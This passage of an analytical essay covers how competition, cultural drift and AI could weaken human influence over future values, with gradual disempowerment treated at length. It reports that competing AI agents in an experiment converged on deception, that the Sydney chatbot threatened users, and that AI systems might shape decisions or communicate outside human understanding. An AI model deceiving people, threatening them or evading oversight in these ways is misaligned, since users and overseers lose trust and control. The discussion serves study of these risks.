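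Bostrom therefore proposes to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that live in ways people value. But a government acting alone would grow more slowly than its less scrupulous rivals, and selection would start again between governments. He concludes that only a "singleton" could avoid this problem, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code, and it might leave most of life unregulated. He concedes that it could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

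Robin Hanson, in *On Evolved Values* (2021), doubts that even a world government would end selection. If a democratic one decided who could reproduce, people would evolve to be good at influencing it, and under an autocrat they would evolve to win the autocrat's favour. Hanson expects our distant descendants to consciously want more descendants. He thinks the only way to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, and that a civilization that did so would risk rotting. In a later addition he allows that some social arrangement might make reproduction go along with other values, though it could be hard to maintain. Bostrom's singleton would need such an arrangement. Its rulers would have to keep adjusting the taxes, because each generation would contain more of the people best at getting round them.

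### How fast selection works

The speed of selection is easy to calculate if children always adopt their parents' values and the holders of one value system multiply faster than the holders of another, by a rate *s* per year. If *p* is the faster group's share of the population, the odds p/(1 − p) grow by a factor of e^(st) over *t* years. This is a case of the replicator rule from evolutionary game theory. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes the rule as one under which types with above-average payoffs grow as a share of the population and types with below-average payoffs shrink.

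To go from 1% to 99%, a group has to raise its odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so the takeover lasts about 9.2/*s* years. With an advantage of 0.1% a year it takes about 9,200 years, and with 1% it takes about 920. In the earlier example of couples with three children and couples with two, *s* is about 1.6% if a generation lasts 25 years, and the takeover lasts about 570 years. A disadvantage too small to notice in a lifetime can therefore nearly eliminate a way of life over the span of recorded history.

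But the advantage has to last. A group that starts at 1% with an advantage of 1% a year reaches only about 2.7% after a century. If new technology then reverses the advantage, the next century undoes the gain. Assadi thinks this helps explain why modern societies can keep so many preferences that put them at a disadvantage. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks slows growth and harms public health. Selection on modern cultures may be weak because no set of institutions stays advantageous for long enough to spread everywhere.

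He doesn't expect this to continue forever. The laws of nature probably limit how efficiently anyone can grow food or run a computer, so technological change should eventually slow, and then selection would have time to work. Population growth might also use up the surplus that lets people indulge their preferences. He is less sure of this, and in the interview he recommends a paper disputing the idea that high-fertility groups must eventually make the whole population grow.

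Competition would work much faster among digital minds. If one type doubled every ten days and another every eleven, the faster type would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about four years. *Evolving Deception* (2026) shows on a small scale how quickly competition can change software's behaviour. AI agents competed at bidding and revised their own strategies between rounds. Agents trying only to win converged on heavy deception, although nobody had told them to deceive. Agents that the researchers guided towards honesty could also win, but their skills carried over less well to other settings. The experiment shows that competition can change how agents behave even when their human owners stay the same, though one kind of contest can't show what would happen in a whole economy.

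### Three ways to stop it

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each in principle prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence.

A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. For example, it might share out property rights in space so that space didn't go to whoever was most willing to sacrifice everything else for speed. History gives mixed evidence on whether such a government will ever exist. Political units have grown from bands to empires and superpowers, but none has ever ruled the world. One country might do so if its economy grew much faster than the others. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% in the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable jump today could take a country from 15% to 95%. But wealth might not be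 enough, since North Korea deters much richer countries with nuclear weapons and artillery. The government would also have to last, and even a million years of world rule would cover only a tiny part of the time the Earth can still support life.

Independent powers might instead restrain themselves by agreement. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They needed no police, because a fisher who found someone else in his spot had good reason to complain. States have occasionally done something similar, as with the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

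Rival states usually find this harder than fishers do, for reasons that Assadi takes from the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Both would do better to divide the disputed resources 60–40 than to fight. But they may hide their real strength from each other, and the weaker country can't be sure that the stronger one won't take the rest later. Money held in escrow, reliable lie detectors or jointly built machines that enforce treaties might help. Technology can also make cheating easier. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking software that would secretly falsify inspections of nuclear warheads. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling fakes.

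Tools that help people cooperate may work against cooperative people in the long run. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population in which some people cooperate if they expect others to, and each type spreads according to its material payoff. AI that makes promises credible lets these people cooperate where they would otherwise have defected. In the model, this creates selection against the preferences that made the AI useful. The result isn't universal, because the direction of evolution is undetermined when different equilibria favour different types. But it is a reason not to assume that better tools for keeping promises will produce more people who want to keep them.

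The third condition would make agreement unnecessary. If nobody could successfully attack anybody else, each group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. Before ocean-going ships reached the Andaman Islands, the foragers who lived there were safe from farmers and did not need to match their numbers. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another, which could protect their inhabitants in a similar way. Nobody knows whether defence will have the advantage before then.

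### Putting a number on it

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a world government is 40%, the chance of strong coordination without one is 30%, and the chance of a strong defensive advantage without either is 30%. The lower bound is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might still let competition decide which values survive. If there is also a 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the bound drops to about 26%.

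The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail. Someone who thinks it would then be only 70% likely should multiply by 0.7, which lowers 29% to about 21%. Assadi wants to show how confident a person has to be to dismiss the possibility, not to argue for any particular number. To push the bound below 1% by relying equally on all three conditions, someone would have to give each about a 78% chance of holding, even supposing that the earlier ones had failed. That is a lot of confidence to have about the far future. But the result depends heavily on the assumption of certainty, and the main reply to the whole argument is an attack on that assumption.

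### Whether patient people can copy the winners

According to this reply, how well people compete need not depend on what they value. If two investors save at the same rate and choose the same shares, their fortunes grow equally fast, even if one wants to build hospitals and the other wants yachts. People with good values could likewise do whatever their most ruthless competitors do, and spend the proceeds on what they care about once they are secure. In the earlier calculation, *s* would be zero, and selection would favour patience but no particular final goal. Assadi traces the idea to Carl Shulman in 2012. Paul Christiano later named it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019).

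Carlsmith takes this reply seriously and distinguishes the labour that gets a job done from the values that direct it. A parent who loves their children but isn't strong can hire a security guard to protect them. Similarly, people might become far worse workers than machines while their values still competed well through machines that worked for them. Carlsmith asks whether good values would still lose if AI reliably did what its owners wanted.

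Some of the damage from competition doesn't depend on whose values are better adapted. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to look for an agreement. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases. He worries more about values that carry a built-in advantage. His extreme example is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up a whole galaxy would let its owner reach the next one 1% sooner, a locust would do it, while an agent that wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips would refuse because it needs the material. Nobody could persuade the locust to agree to stop, because it loses nothing it cares about by burning the galaxy.

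Carlsmith also lists less exotic disadvantages. Good people may refuse to lie or steal, or to use the most effective strategy if it involves tyranny or suffering. They may have frail human bodies to protect, and they may spend resources on keeping their values stable while their rivals don't care what their successors want. Some ideas are easier to spread than others. Anyone who hopes for a long reflection faces a further disadvantage, because people who stop to reflect may lose to people who don't, even when the hasty ones are making mistakes by their own standards.

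An audience member objected that bad values can be a competitive handicap too. Carlsmith agreed, and admitted it was slightly unfair to pick the most dangerous rival from every imaginable value system, since real competition might never produce it. But he sees a steady pressure toward locust-like values, because agents gain an edge when they start to value growth for its own sake. One commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at around 80%, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by only about a fifth. Carlsmith had said in the talk he was surprised by how confident people are about space warfare.

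The reply also works much better for some values than for others. Someone who wants there to be hospitals in a thousand years can put off building them, but someone who thinks lying is wrong can't put off being honest, because the lies told in the meantime would still be wrong. Much of ordinary morality restricts how people may pursue their goals, and nobody can honour such a restriction by postponing it. Even when a value can be postponed, people may stop holding it in the meantime. A people that gave up its festivals for twenty generations, meaning to bring them back after victory, might no longer miss them by then. AGI whose goals never changed could perhaps preserve the intention to bring them back.

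It is also uncertain how bad a fully competitive world would be. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and that any such mind may be conscious. He suggests that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature, which has good and bad sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that competition without coercion has been a major force for human progress, but warns that competitive pressure could make societies hand functions over to AI whether or not people end up better off. Markets serve people's wants but, as Carlsmith says, weight those wants by how much money is behind them. They would therefore keep serving good values only while people with good values could pay.

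He himself thinks that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, and that this is frightening. He compares such restraint to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

### What competition leaves for correction

If this argument is broadly correct, outcome control is out of reach for any group whose rivals could overtake it. People could settle later values only if they had a very strong defence or acted together worldwide. But a world government strong enough to hold back competition could also impose its own values on everyone born afterwards, which is the danger Lewis described.

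Corrective control is in a better position, because it doesn't require anyone to win forever. Suppose a bloc with half the world's wealth gives up half a percentage point of annual growth to protect something it values. Its share falls to about 27% after 200 years and to less than 1% after 1,000. That is ruinous in the end, but two centuries is a long time to look for a way of protecting the same thing that sacrifices less growth, or to persuade others to accept the same restriction, which would stop the bloc's share from falling.

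Persuasion can also work directly against selection, since children don't always adopt their parents' values. If a fraction *m* of the faster-growing group adopts the other group's values each year, the faster-growing group's share levels off at 1 − m/s, where *s* is its annual growth advantage. With *s* at 1% and *m* at 0.5%, it stops at half the population, and if *m* is as large as *s*, the group never takes over. To keep the share down, the persuasion has to continue for as long as the growth advantage does.

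Both kinds of correction need time. If one group of digital minds doubled every ten days and another every eleven, the slower group's share would fall from 50% to 27% in about five months. Bostrom adds that groups that can see their way of life is going to lose may abandon it early to stay competitive. A government that notices the trend could therefore drop the value it wanted to protect, unless it has good reason to think its rivals will hold back too.

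## The case that modern culture drifts without guidance

Bostrom fears that competition will strip away whatever doesn't help people survive. Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry, because he thinks competition between whole cultures has become too weak to keep their shared norms functional. The norms therefore wander, a process he calls cultural drift, and he argues that a civilization whose norms wander far enough will shrink until another replaces it. His index of writings on the subject, *My Culture Posts*, starts with an essay from April 2024, and he was still adding to the argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in October 2026.

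### How selection kept norms adaptive

Hanson treats culture as a second kind of natural selection. People get their genes from two parents, but they copy habits from everyone around them, so useful habits can spread much faster than useful genes. *Culture As A Cruel Master* adds that people copy goals as well as methods from those they admire. A student who imitates a successful surgeon may pick up the surgeon's views on when to marry along with the surgical technique.

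In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview on the blog Nothing Human, Hanson argues that a farmer can try a new seed alone, and the neighbours can copy it if it works, but nobody can try a new marriage law alone. People can't easily compare such norms within one society, so the norms improve mainly when societies with better ones outgrow or absorb the others, which requires many societies. His extreme example is the organ trade, which he says only Iran permits, so the rest of the world has one trial to learn from.

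Hanson's evidence that selection between groups matters so much comes from analogies. He says that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rainforests, than from large open ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. When Ivan asked how large the difference was in biology, Hanson could only say that it was substantial.

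On this account, whether norms stay adaptive depends on four conditions, and Hanson thinks all of them have worsened since 1700. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, he calls his estimates of these conditions the primary evidence that there may be a big problem.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, under a single elite culture |
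| Selection | War, famine or disease could finish off a culture that went wrong | Cultures rarely die, and differences in birth rates do most of the selecting |
| Change in surroundings | The world economy doubles in about 1,000 years | It doubles in under 20 years |
| Change from within | Slow and mostly unnoticed | Fast, and often deliberate |

Hanson's figure of hundreds of thousands of cultures in 1700 is plausible, since the world then had roughly 600 million people and he puts peasant cultures at about a thousand members each. States later merged these cultures by imposing common languages, schools and markets. The number today depends on which differences count. Hanson counts only those that affect which groups last, such as how people marry and raise children, and ignores food, clothes and favourite films. Ivan objected that religious and secular people still differ in the ways Hanson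 counts. Hanson replied that even ten varieties would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands. Some readers of Overcoming Bias think variety is already recovering as the internet splits into separate communities, but another pointed out that members of those communities still live under the same laws.

The toy model from the first section shows how these conditions combine if its reference point is whatever norms would be most adaptive, which changes with technology. If the reference point moves by 0.1 a generation and selection closes a tenth of the gap each generation, norms trail it by 1 on average. If it moves by 1 a generation and selection closes only a hundredth of the gap, norms trail it by about 10 after ten generations and eventually by 100.

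Hanson blames activism for most of the change that comes from within a culture. Once most teenagers went to high school, they formed youth cultures, many of which set out to change society. His surveys suggest that the young win at least three-quarters of their conflicts with the old. In *Yay Adaptivist Activists* he argues that activism has changed culture more than technology has. Activists usually act for moral or political reasons and seldom ask whether a change will help their society last. A change can therefore be cultural drift without being moral drift. The abolition of slavery wasn't moral drift, because campaigners fought for it on purpose, but it could still be cultural drift if it made societies less adaptive.

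Assadi also thinks selection on modern cultures may be weak, and sees this as one reason they can keep preferences that hold them back. Hanson sees this weakness as the problem. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues against a world government that would protect shared human values from competition, because those values are already drifting fast and so aren't worth protecting in their present form. The worries about competition and drift could both be justified, since firms compete fiercely over products while very little selects among norms for raising children. Hanson also expects selection to return eventually, when cultures that kept growing replace the one that drifted.

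### Falling birth rates

Low fertility is Hanson's main sign that something has gone wrong, and it led him to the subject. He noticed that innovation stops in standard growth models if population keeps falling. When he looked for the causes of low fertility, he found about half a dozen cultural trends, including later parenthood and more intensive parenting.

Random changes should partly cancel out, so trends that all point the same way suggest a common cause. One reader of Overcoming Bias recalled that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, compare low fertility to a peacock's tail. If people win prestige through long education and demanding careers, and others copy them, small families can spread even though they leave fewer descendants. Selection among ideas would then be strong and would favour norms that reduce births. Someone replied that "drift" could cover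 this too, since it meant any change that selection doesn't keep in check. But the distinction matters for correcting the trend, because mild correction works much less well against a steady push than against random movement.

Falling births would reduce innovation. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, the present generation and all those after it would add up to only four times the present generation. If everyone contributed the same number of new ideas, they would produce a limited number of ideas however long humanity lasted. Hanson expects innovation to stop in 50 to 100 years.

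Ivan considers the forecast of stagnation the weakest part of the argument. As Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes, the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson cites, wrote that its results "are not a forecast". Boyd thinks modern scientific institutions depend less on population size than village tinkering did, and Hanson replies that Boyd has probably missed the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but has doubted that it would arrive in time. Ivan found this too pessimistic, and recent progress in AI makes it even harder to defend. However, more innovation would not make a culture's norms adaptive, so the prospect of such AI answers only the forecast of stagnation, not the rest of the argument.

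Hanson expects small, fertile religious groups to inherit the world. The Amish, a Christian community that limits its use of modern technology, number about 400,000 and have doubled every 20 years for over a century. At that rate they would number about 410 million in 200 years and 13 billion in 300. The Haredim, strictly observant Jews, are growing at a similar pace. Hanson compares both groups to the early Christians, who he says doubled every 20 years for three centuries and then took over the Roman Empire.

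This projection depends heavily on how many members leave. If an additional quarter of each 25-year generation left the Amish, they would number about 415 million after 300 years instead of 13 billion. Ivan describes people in Israel steadily moving from the strictest communities to more moderate ones and then to secular life, and sees no obvious reason for this to stop. Hanson replies that people leave partly because there is a large, rich society to join. Once that society has shrunk, those who leave may have no high civilization to join, and the groups they form nearby need not value technology or open inquiry.

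This is a good answer about numbers, but it doesn't show that the groups would stay the same. A group that becomes a majority can no longer leave defence, research and most of government to its neighbours, as a tiny minority can. Hanson himself expects that if the Amish or Haredim won out, they would eventually trade more widely, grow rich, merge into a single culture and start drifting too. The early Christians are a poor example of values surviving growth, since some refused to serve in armies and their successors ran an empire that depended on one. They also gained many followers by conversion, which is faster than having children.

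### Whether companies drift

Hanson uses companies as a more visible case of cultural change because people rarely see a whole civilization's norms change. In *Romantic Decay as Cultural Drift* (2025), he writes that the biggest firms last only about 20 years on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Tangible assets account for about 10% of their stock value, and he attributes the rest to culture. Programmes to change a firm's culture take about five years, and about two-thirds fail. He concludes that firms die mainly because their cultures go bad, and that corporate culture improves on average only because new firms replace old ones.

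Watson's *Why companies die* credits the lifespan figure to Richard Foster of the Yale School of Management, who found that the average had fallen from 67 years in the 1920s to 15. IMD's *Why corporate lifespans are shrinking* (2026) also gives a figure below 20 years, but attributes the decline to faster technological change and a focus on shareholder value. If firms stay in the index for 20 years on average, about 25 of the 500 leave each year. But a firm can leave for reasons other than a bad culture. Most of the public companies that disappeared in a Santa Fe Institute study cited by Watson had merged or been bought, and a buyer may want a firm because it is well run.

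That study also found that firms die at similar rates regardless of age. If bad habits built up over time, older firms should die faster, unless they had lasted that long because they were sturdier to begin with.

Luck could also explain why large firms decline, as a reader of *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, a post in which Hanson repeats the analogy, pointed out. Suppose a firm's size reflects lasting quality and passing luck in equal measure. A firm three standard deviations above average will later be only one and a half above it, on average, even if its employees work exactly as before. The Acquirer's Multiple (2020) reports a finding by the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin that investors would have earned unusually good returns by buying shares removed from the S&P 500 and betting against those added. This fits the luck explanation because it suggests that investors had given too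 much weight to recent fortunes, but it doesn't rule out decline inside the removed firms.

Luck and drift can overlap. Hanson suggests that romances fade partly because couples get together when their first impressions are unusually good, so later accidental changes tend to make things worse. A firm's culture could decline in the same way. But if the firm was lucky in its product or market, its decline isn't evidence about its culture.

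The other two figures are weaker evidence than Hanson needs. Patents, brands, software and expected growth also contribute to the value that tangible assets don't explain, so culture can't account for all of it. The failure rate resembles an old rule of thumb in management writing that 70% of change programmes fail. Little systematic evidence supports that rule. A programme can also fail because its aims were too ambitious.

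More direct evidence suggests that company cultures barely change. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, used one of the largest datasets on corporate culture and found that firms with strong or weak cultures tended to stay that way over the next decade. Stable differences between firms, which the researchers trace to founding, explained most of the variation. A culture that stays the same can still become a bad fit when the firm's market changes. In a book excerpted in McKinsey's *Creative destruction*, Foster and Sarah Kaplan argue that firms fail because their cultures resist change even when the threat is clear. If they are right, slowing cultural change, which Hanson's diagnosis would favour, could make matters worse.

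### Whether norms have to be adaptive

The post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is bad. If the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection would be working as it normally does. The losses Hanson regrets, such as those of democracy and open inquiry, are losses by the standards of the disappearing culture. A commenter accepted this and replied that Romans who loved their culture also had reason to prevent its fall.

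In *Pay Pariah Cults?* Hanson argues that people who want something to survive must tie it to an "adaptive package", even if that requires big compromises. Adaptiveness is then a condition for lasting, but people still need a separate moral standard to decide what deserves to last. Hanson has listed 32 modern trends, including the abolition of slavery, weaker racial discrimination and mass democracy, and polled people on which are maladaptive. Few people would want to bring slavery back even if it helped a society to grow. One reader wrote that it would be better to live by good values for a while than to last longer with bad ones. That is a reasonable view, but a society might be able to last by giving up something it values much less.

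It is also unclear whether selection among cultures is the only way to repair bad norms. The same reader pointed out that scientists can now breed better crops, so farming can improve without famine eliminating the societies that farm badly. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens argues that selection isn't necessary to explain how cultural practices become well adapted. He combines selection with cultural attraction theory, which holds that people reshape ideas as they learn them, often in similar directions. If this process still works, norms can improve even when cultures rarely die out.

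Hanson answers that people often reason well about facts but not about values. Fertility is a useful test of this claim because governments can measure it and many people already see its fall as a problem. If several free, rich countries brought births back to replacement level through policy or persuasion, they would have corrected a shared norm without a rival culture replacing them.

### Steering with markets

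Some of Hanson's possible remedies would restore old conditions, such as premodern poverty or war, a world split into dozens of insular cultures, or the norms of successful cultures before 1700. In July 2026, on Overcoming Bias, he set aside collapse and fragmentation as terrible or infeasible and proposed replacing accidental selection with deliberate steering. This requires knowledge of how to manage culture, capable government and a change of values, as set out in the first section. He would start with companies, where better management of culture could be very profitable. If people won't value adaptation itself, he hopes they might value achievements that the collapse of civilization would delay, such as a million people living in space.

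A society could pursue adaptation indirectly by letting capitalism run more of life, including government and fertility. Hanson told Ivan that for-profit orphanages would produce plenty of children if the owners could sell them at 18, and acknowledged that laws against slavery forbid this. He also doubts that capitalism would do much to support abstract inquiry, the value he most wants to save. This remedy could keep a civilization growing while discarding much of what people wanted to protect. Hanson suggests that drift might end soon after AI replaced humans throughout the economy, since capitalism already runs most of the AI world, but human norms could then matter very little.

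Hanson's favourite remedy is futarchy, a form of government in which people choose a measure of success and traders in betting markets estimate how well the country would score on it with and without a proposed policy. The government adopts the policy if the estimated score is higher with it. To prevent collapse, Hanson would give perhaps 30% of the weight to a sacred long-term goal, such as settling space or achieving immortality, and the rest to ordinary goods like peace, income and leisure. Suppose a policy would raise the sacred score by 10 points and lower the ordinary score by 4. With a 30% weight on the sacred goal, the total would rise by 0.2 and the government would adopt the policy, but with a 20% weight the total would fall by 1.2 and the government would reject it. Hanson wants the goal to be sacred because people may take pride in suffering for it, whereas they tend to abandon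 a mundane goal when it becomes hard to pursue.

Culture is too complicated for traders to judge a policy's whole effect at once, so Hanson would let them bet on separate links between causes and effects. At a company, one trader might estimate how a new pay scheme would affect trust between staff, and another how trust would affect the share price. He wants to test this at many firms before anyone tries it on a civilization. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) reports that several cryptocurrency organisations and an Indian health agency are testing futarchy, though on a much smaller scale than governing a large country.

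The hardest problem is slow feedback. Traders at a company can check its share price within months, but nobody would know for centuries whether a change in schooling had helped people settle space. At 3% interest, a prize of $100 due in 200 years is worth about 27 cents today, so few people would study the question carefully unless the market paid them sooner. Hanson proposes small experiments, which could help, though they would reveal early effects more easily than late ones.

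Hanson admits that most possible solutions to drift give humanity "little conscious collective control over its future", but he presents futarchy as an exception. How much control futarchy would give later generations depends on how sacred the goal became. If citizens could lower the 30% weight after finding that it made their lives worse, they would have corrective control. If they were too ashamed to lower it, the generation that chose the goal would have a good deal of outcome control over them.

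## The case that AI erodes human influence over values

Human norms could also lose their influence without anyone losing a war, an election or a conflict with AI. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. People would still vote, shop and own shares, but these activities would have less and less effect on society, including on the values their children grew up with.

### The premises

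The argument starts from the claim that large social systems, such as economies and governments, on balance serve people fairly well, in that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them. These systems also produce wars and pollution, as 80,000 Hours concedes in its summary of Kulveit and colleagues.

Besides voting and choosing what to buy, people influence these systems because the systems can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, a company needs staff, and a film studio needs an audience. Even leaders who don't care about these people have to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose rulers have less reason to listen to their citizens because the state lives off oil or other resources instead of taxes. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which has a great deal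 of oil but is still a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Many rich countries would also have strong institutions in place before entering an AI economy.

The next premise is that AI removes the need for people. Suppose wages make up 60% of a country's income and the state taxes all income at the same rate. A general strike would cost the state at least 60% of its revenue while it lasted. If AI did nearly all the work and wages fell to 5% of income, the same strike might cost only 5%. Citizens would still have their votes, but a government that ignored them would risk losing much less revenue.

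Competition would push organizations to replace people with AI even where leaders would prefer to keep them on. A bank whose AI trades better than its rivals' staff makes money, so the rivals buy AI too. None of the banks' leaders feel disempowered at this stage, because the early adopters are winning. Later, a company's share price might fall when its board overrules the AI, and officials might no longer understand a public service well enough to change it. AI systems may also pursue their instructions more single-mindedly than people do. A clerk can refuse to process a cruel order and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, so replacing them with AI removes an informal check on those in power.

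Formal controls can weaken even if the law stays the same. Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND, who worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon to model this process, describes three ways this could happen in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. An organisation can automate people out of a decision, or it can in effect make AI systems members of the group that decides. Boudreaux thinks the subtlest way is agenda control, in which people still make the choice but AI draws up the options. For example, a minister might choose between three draft laws without knowing that the AI had left out a fourth.

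Finally, losses of human influence in one system spread to the others. If people come to admire those who hand decisions to AI, legislators will find it easier to let AI systems hold property. Firms run by AI would then grow richer and could pay for more entertainment and advertising that presents handing decisions to AI as progress. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that human influence might never recover from such a spiral, and that in the extreme case the economy might stop providing what people need to live.

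### Why the AI need not be hostile

The argument above applies even if every AI system does what its owners ask. The trouble would come from what the owners ask for and from the combined results. In most stories about losing control to AI, by contrast, a system hides its aims and seizes power.

A media company might tell its AI to increase the time people spend watching. The AI does so, and viewers come to prefer whatever holds their attention best. A campaign team then tells another AI to win these viewers' votes, and it does so by appealing to their new tastes. Both systems do what they were told without deceiving anyone, but few people would have chosen the resulting change in what the public prefers. This is moral drift as defined at the start, and AI caused much of it.

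David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview with Wiblin that ordinary competition would lead to a race to the bottom even if everyone had an AI perfectly aligned with them. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI does what its developer or owner wants, a company's AI will serve the company and a ministry's will serve the ministry. If it promotes what humanity would want after careful thought, gradual disempowerment is nearly impossible by definition. Much of the dispute between Kulveit and colleagues and their critics comes from using the word differently.

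### When machines pass ideas to each other

Until now, an idea could survive only if people held it and passed it on. A creed that told its followers to stop eating would die out with them, and a fashion that nobody liked would not last. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help small groups seize power, rejects most of the gradual disempowerment argument. But he agrees that culture has so far had to keep people alive and economically useful, and that this limit would disappear once AI could do the work.

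AI already writes much of what people read, but a human reader can still lose interest and stop passing it on. The larger change comes when AI systems learn from what other AI systems have produced. Kulveit and colleagues cite the early example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and, in early 2023, declared its love for a journalist and threatened some users. Microsoft quickly restricted it, but people had already posted the conversations and written about them, and later models that learned from web text could imitate the character. People spread the Sydney conversations because they found them funny or alarming, but software agents that negotiate, write reports for one another and share notes could pass on habits even if no person found them interesting.

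Whether an idea spreads can depend on how many of its holders are machines. Suppose people tend to drop an idea, so each person who holds it passes it to only 0.8 new holders on average, while each machine passes it to 1.5. If people make up 90% of the holders, the average is 0.87 and the idea dies out. If they make up only 30%, the average is 1.29 and it spreads. The idea starts to spread once machines make up more than about 29% of holders. These numbers are invented, but they show that an idea most people dislike could spread well before machines made up most of its holders.

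Culture among machines might have plenty of the variety and selection that Hanson finds lacking in modern culture, since software can copy itself and change quickly. But selection would favour whatever machines copy and their owners pay for, which may or may not be compatible with human life. Duvenaud warns that culture, which has mostly served human flourishing, could become a replicator in its own right and drift in ways that harm people.

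People might also find such a culture hard to follow. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned in a *Science* editorial that groups of interacting AI systems may develop forms of communication that move away from human language and thought, according to *Cảnh báo AI đang tiến hóa vượt ngoài tầm hiểu biết*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. People have to notice a problem before they can correct it, so they can't object to a convention among AI purchasing agents that none of them has ever seen.

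### Owners and consumers

Davidson mainly objects to the claim that people who lose their work would also lose their influence. People would stop earning wages, but some would own the AI and receive its profits. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, because anyone could make more AI systems. If the wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50%. A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' announcement made a similar point about companies. Shareholders seldom understand what their firms do, yet they get most of the surplus and could probably spend it on any goal they chose, however unusual.

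Defenders answer that ownership protects people only as long as the state enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on dividends would have no other income if they lost their shares. People can also keep legal title after losing real power. The British tax authority collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how it is spent. Critics can fairly reply that English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and James II was deposed. If today's owners resemble those kings, we can expect them to see the threat and fight.

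Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small number of people. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of a few states and AI companies could all lose control, since they are few enough to strike a deal and their own AI could warn them. He guesses that complete human disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Another commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' post put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment at roughly 40%, but that figure also covered extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy, so the two may not disagree much.

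The outcome Davidson considers more likely would still severely reduce most people's influence over values. If a few hundred owners keep control and eight billion other people lose it, humanity has kept control only in the sense that Lewis feared. Whether such a group could then make its values permanent is a separate question. Davidson's objection counters the claim that AI will leave everyone powerless, but it is much weaker against the claim that ordinary citizens will lose their say.

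He also doubts that people would lose their culture. AI may supply most of it, but people with money would still decide what to buy. Those whom AI had hooked or manipulated would visibly do badly and lose status, so the next generation would copy the people who had chosen better and flourished.

This view of whom people copy is optimistic, because the habits that bring prestige can be bad for the group, as Boyd and Richerson's account of low fertility suggests. The deeper problem is that culture shapes what consumers want. If AI systems make most of what a child sees and hears, the child's later purchases will partly reflect what the child learned from them. Human ownership of those systems may not solve this, because a company that earns money from attention may not want to teach anything better. However, good writing may become cheap. If a small budget is enough to make something as engaging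 as anything else on offer, a minority who cared about human interests could still compete for an audience.

### AI that speaks for people

Some critics think AI itself would solve the problem, because if everyone had a capable AI that gave honest advice, people would ask what was coming, learn that they were losing control and do something about it. In a discussion under *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant put hope in corrigible AI, which would act as part of the person or group it served and have no projects of its own. This is an objection to the premise that people lose the ability to steer systems once they stop doing the work in them, since a client who knows no law can still direct a good lawyer.

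If citizens get AI representatives, companies and governments will probably get them too, and will often be able to pay for better ones. A large company's AI systems can share information and work towards one goal, while those of a million citizens would be following a million different instructions. Representatives would help citizens a little, but citizens could still lose influence relative to companies and governments.

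People may also not ask for the advice they need. A commenter in the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies the wishes of unwise people will not create wisdom. Someone may want to live well in twenty years but also want not to think about it today. An AI that respects the second wish is following instructions, even if the person ends up miserable. Developers could build AI that favours its users' more considered wishes, but then the developers would be supplying the wisdom, and the AI would be changing its users on purpose. The commenter was unsure which side was right.

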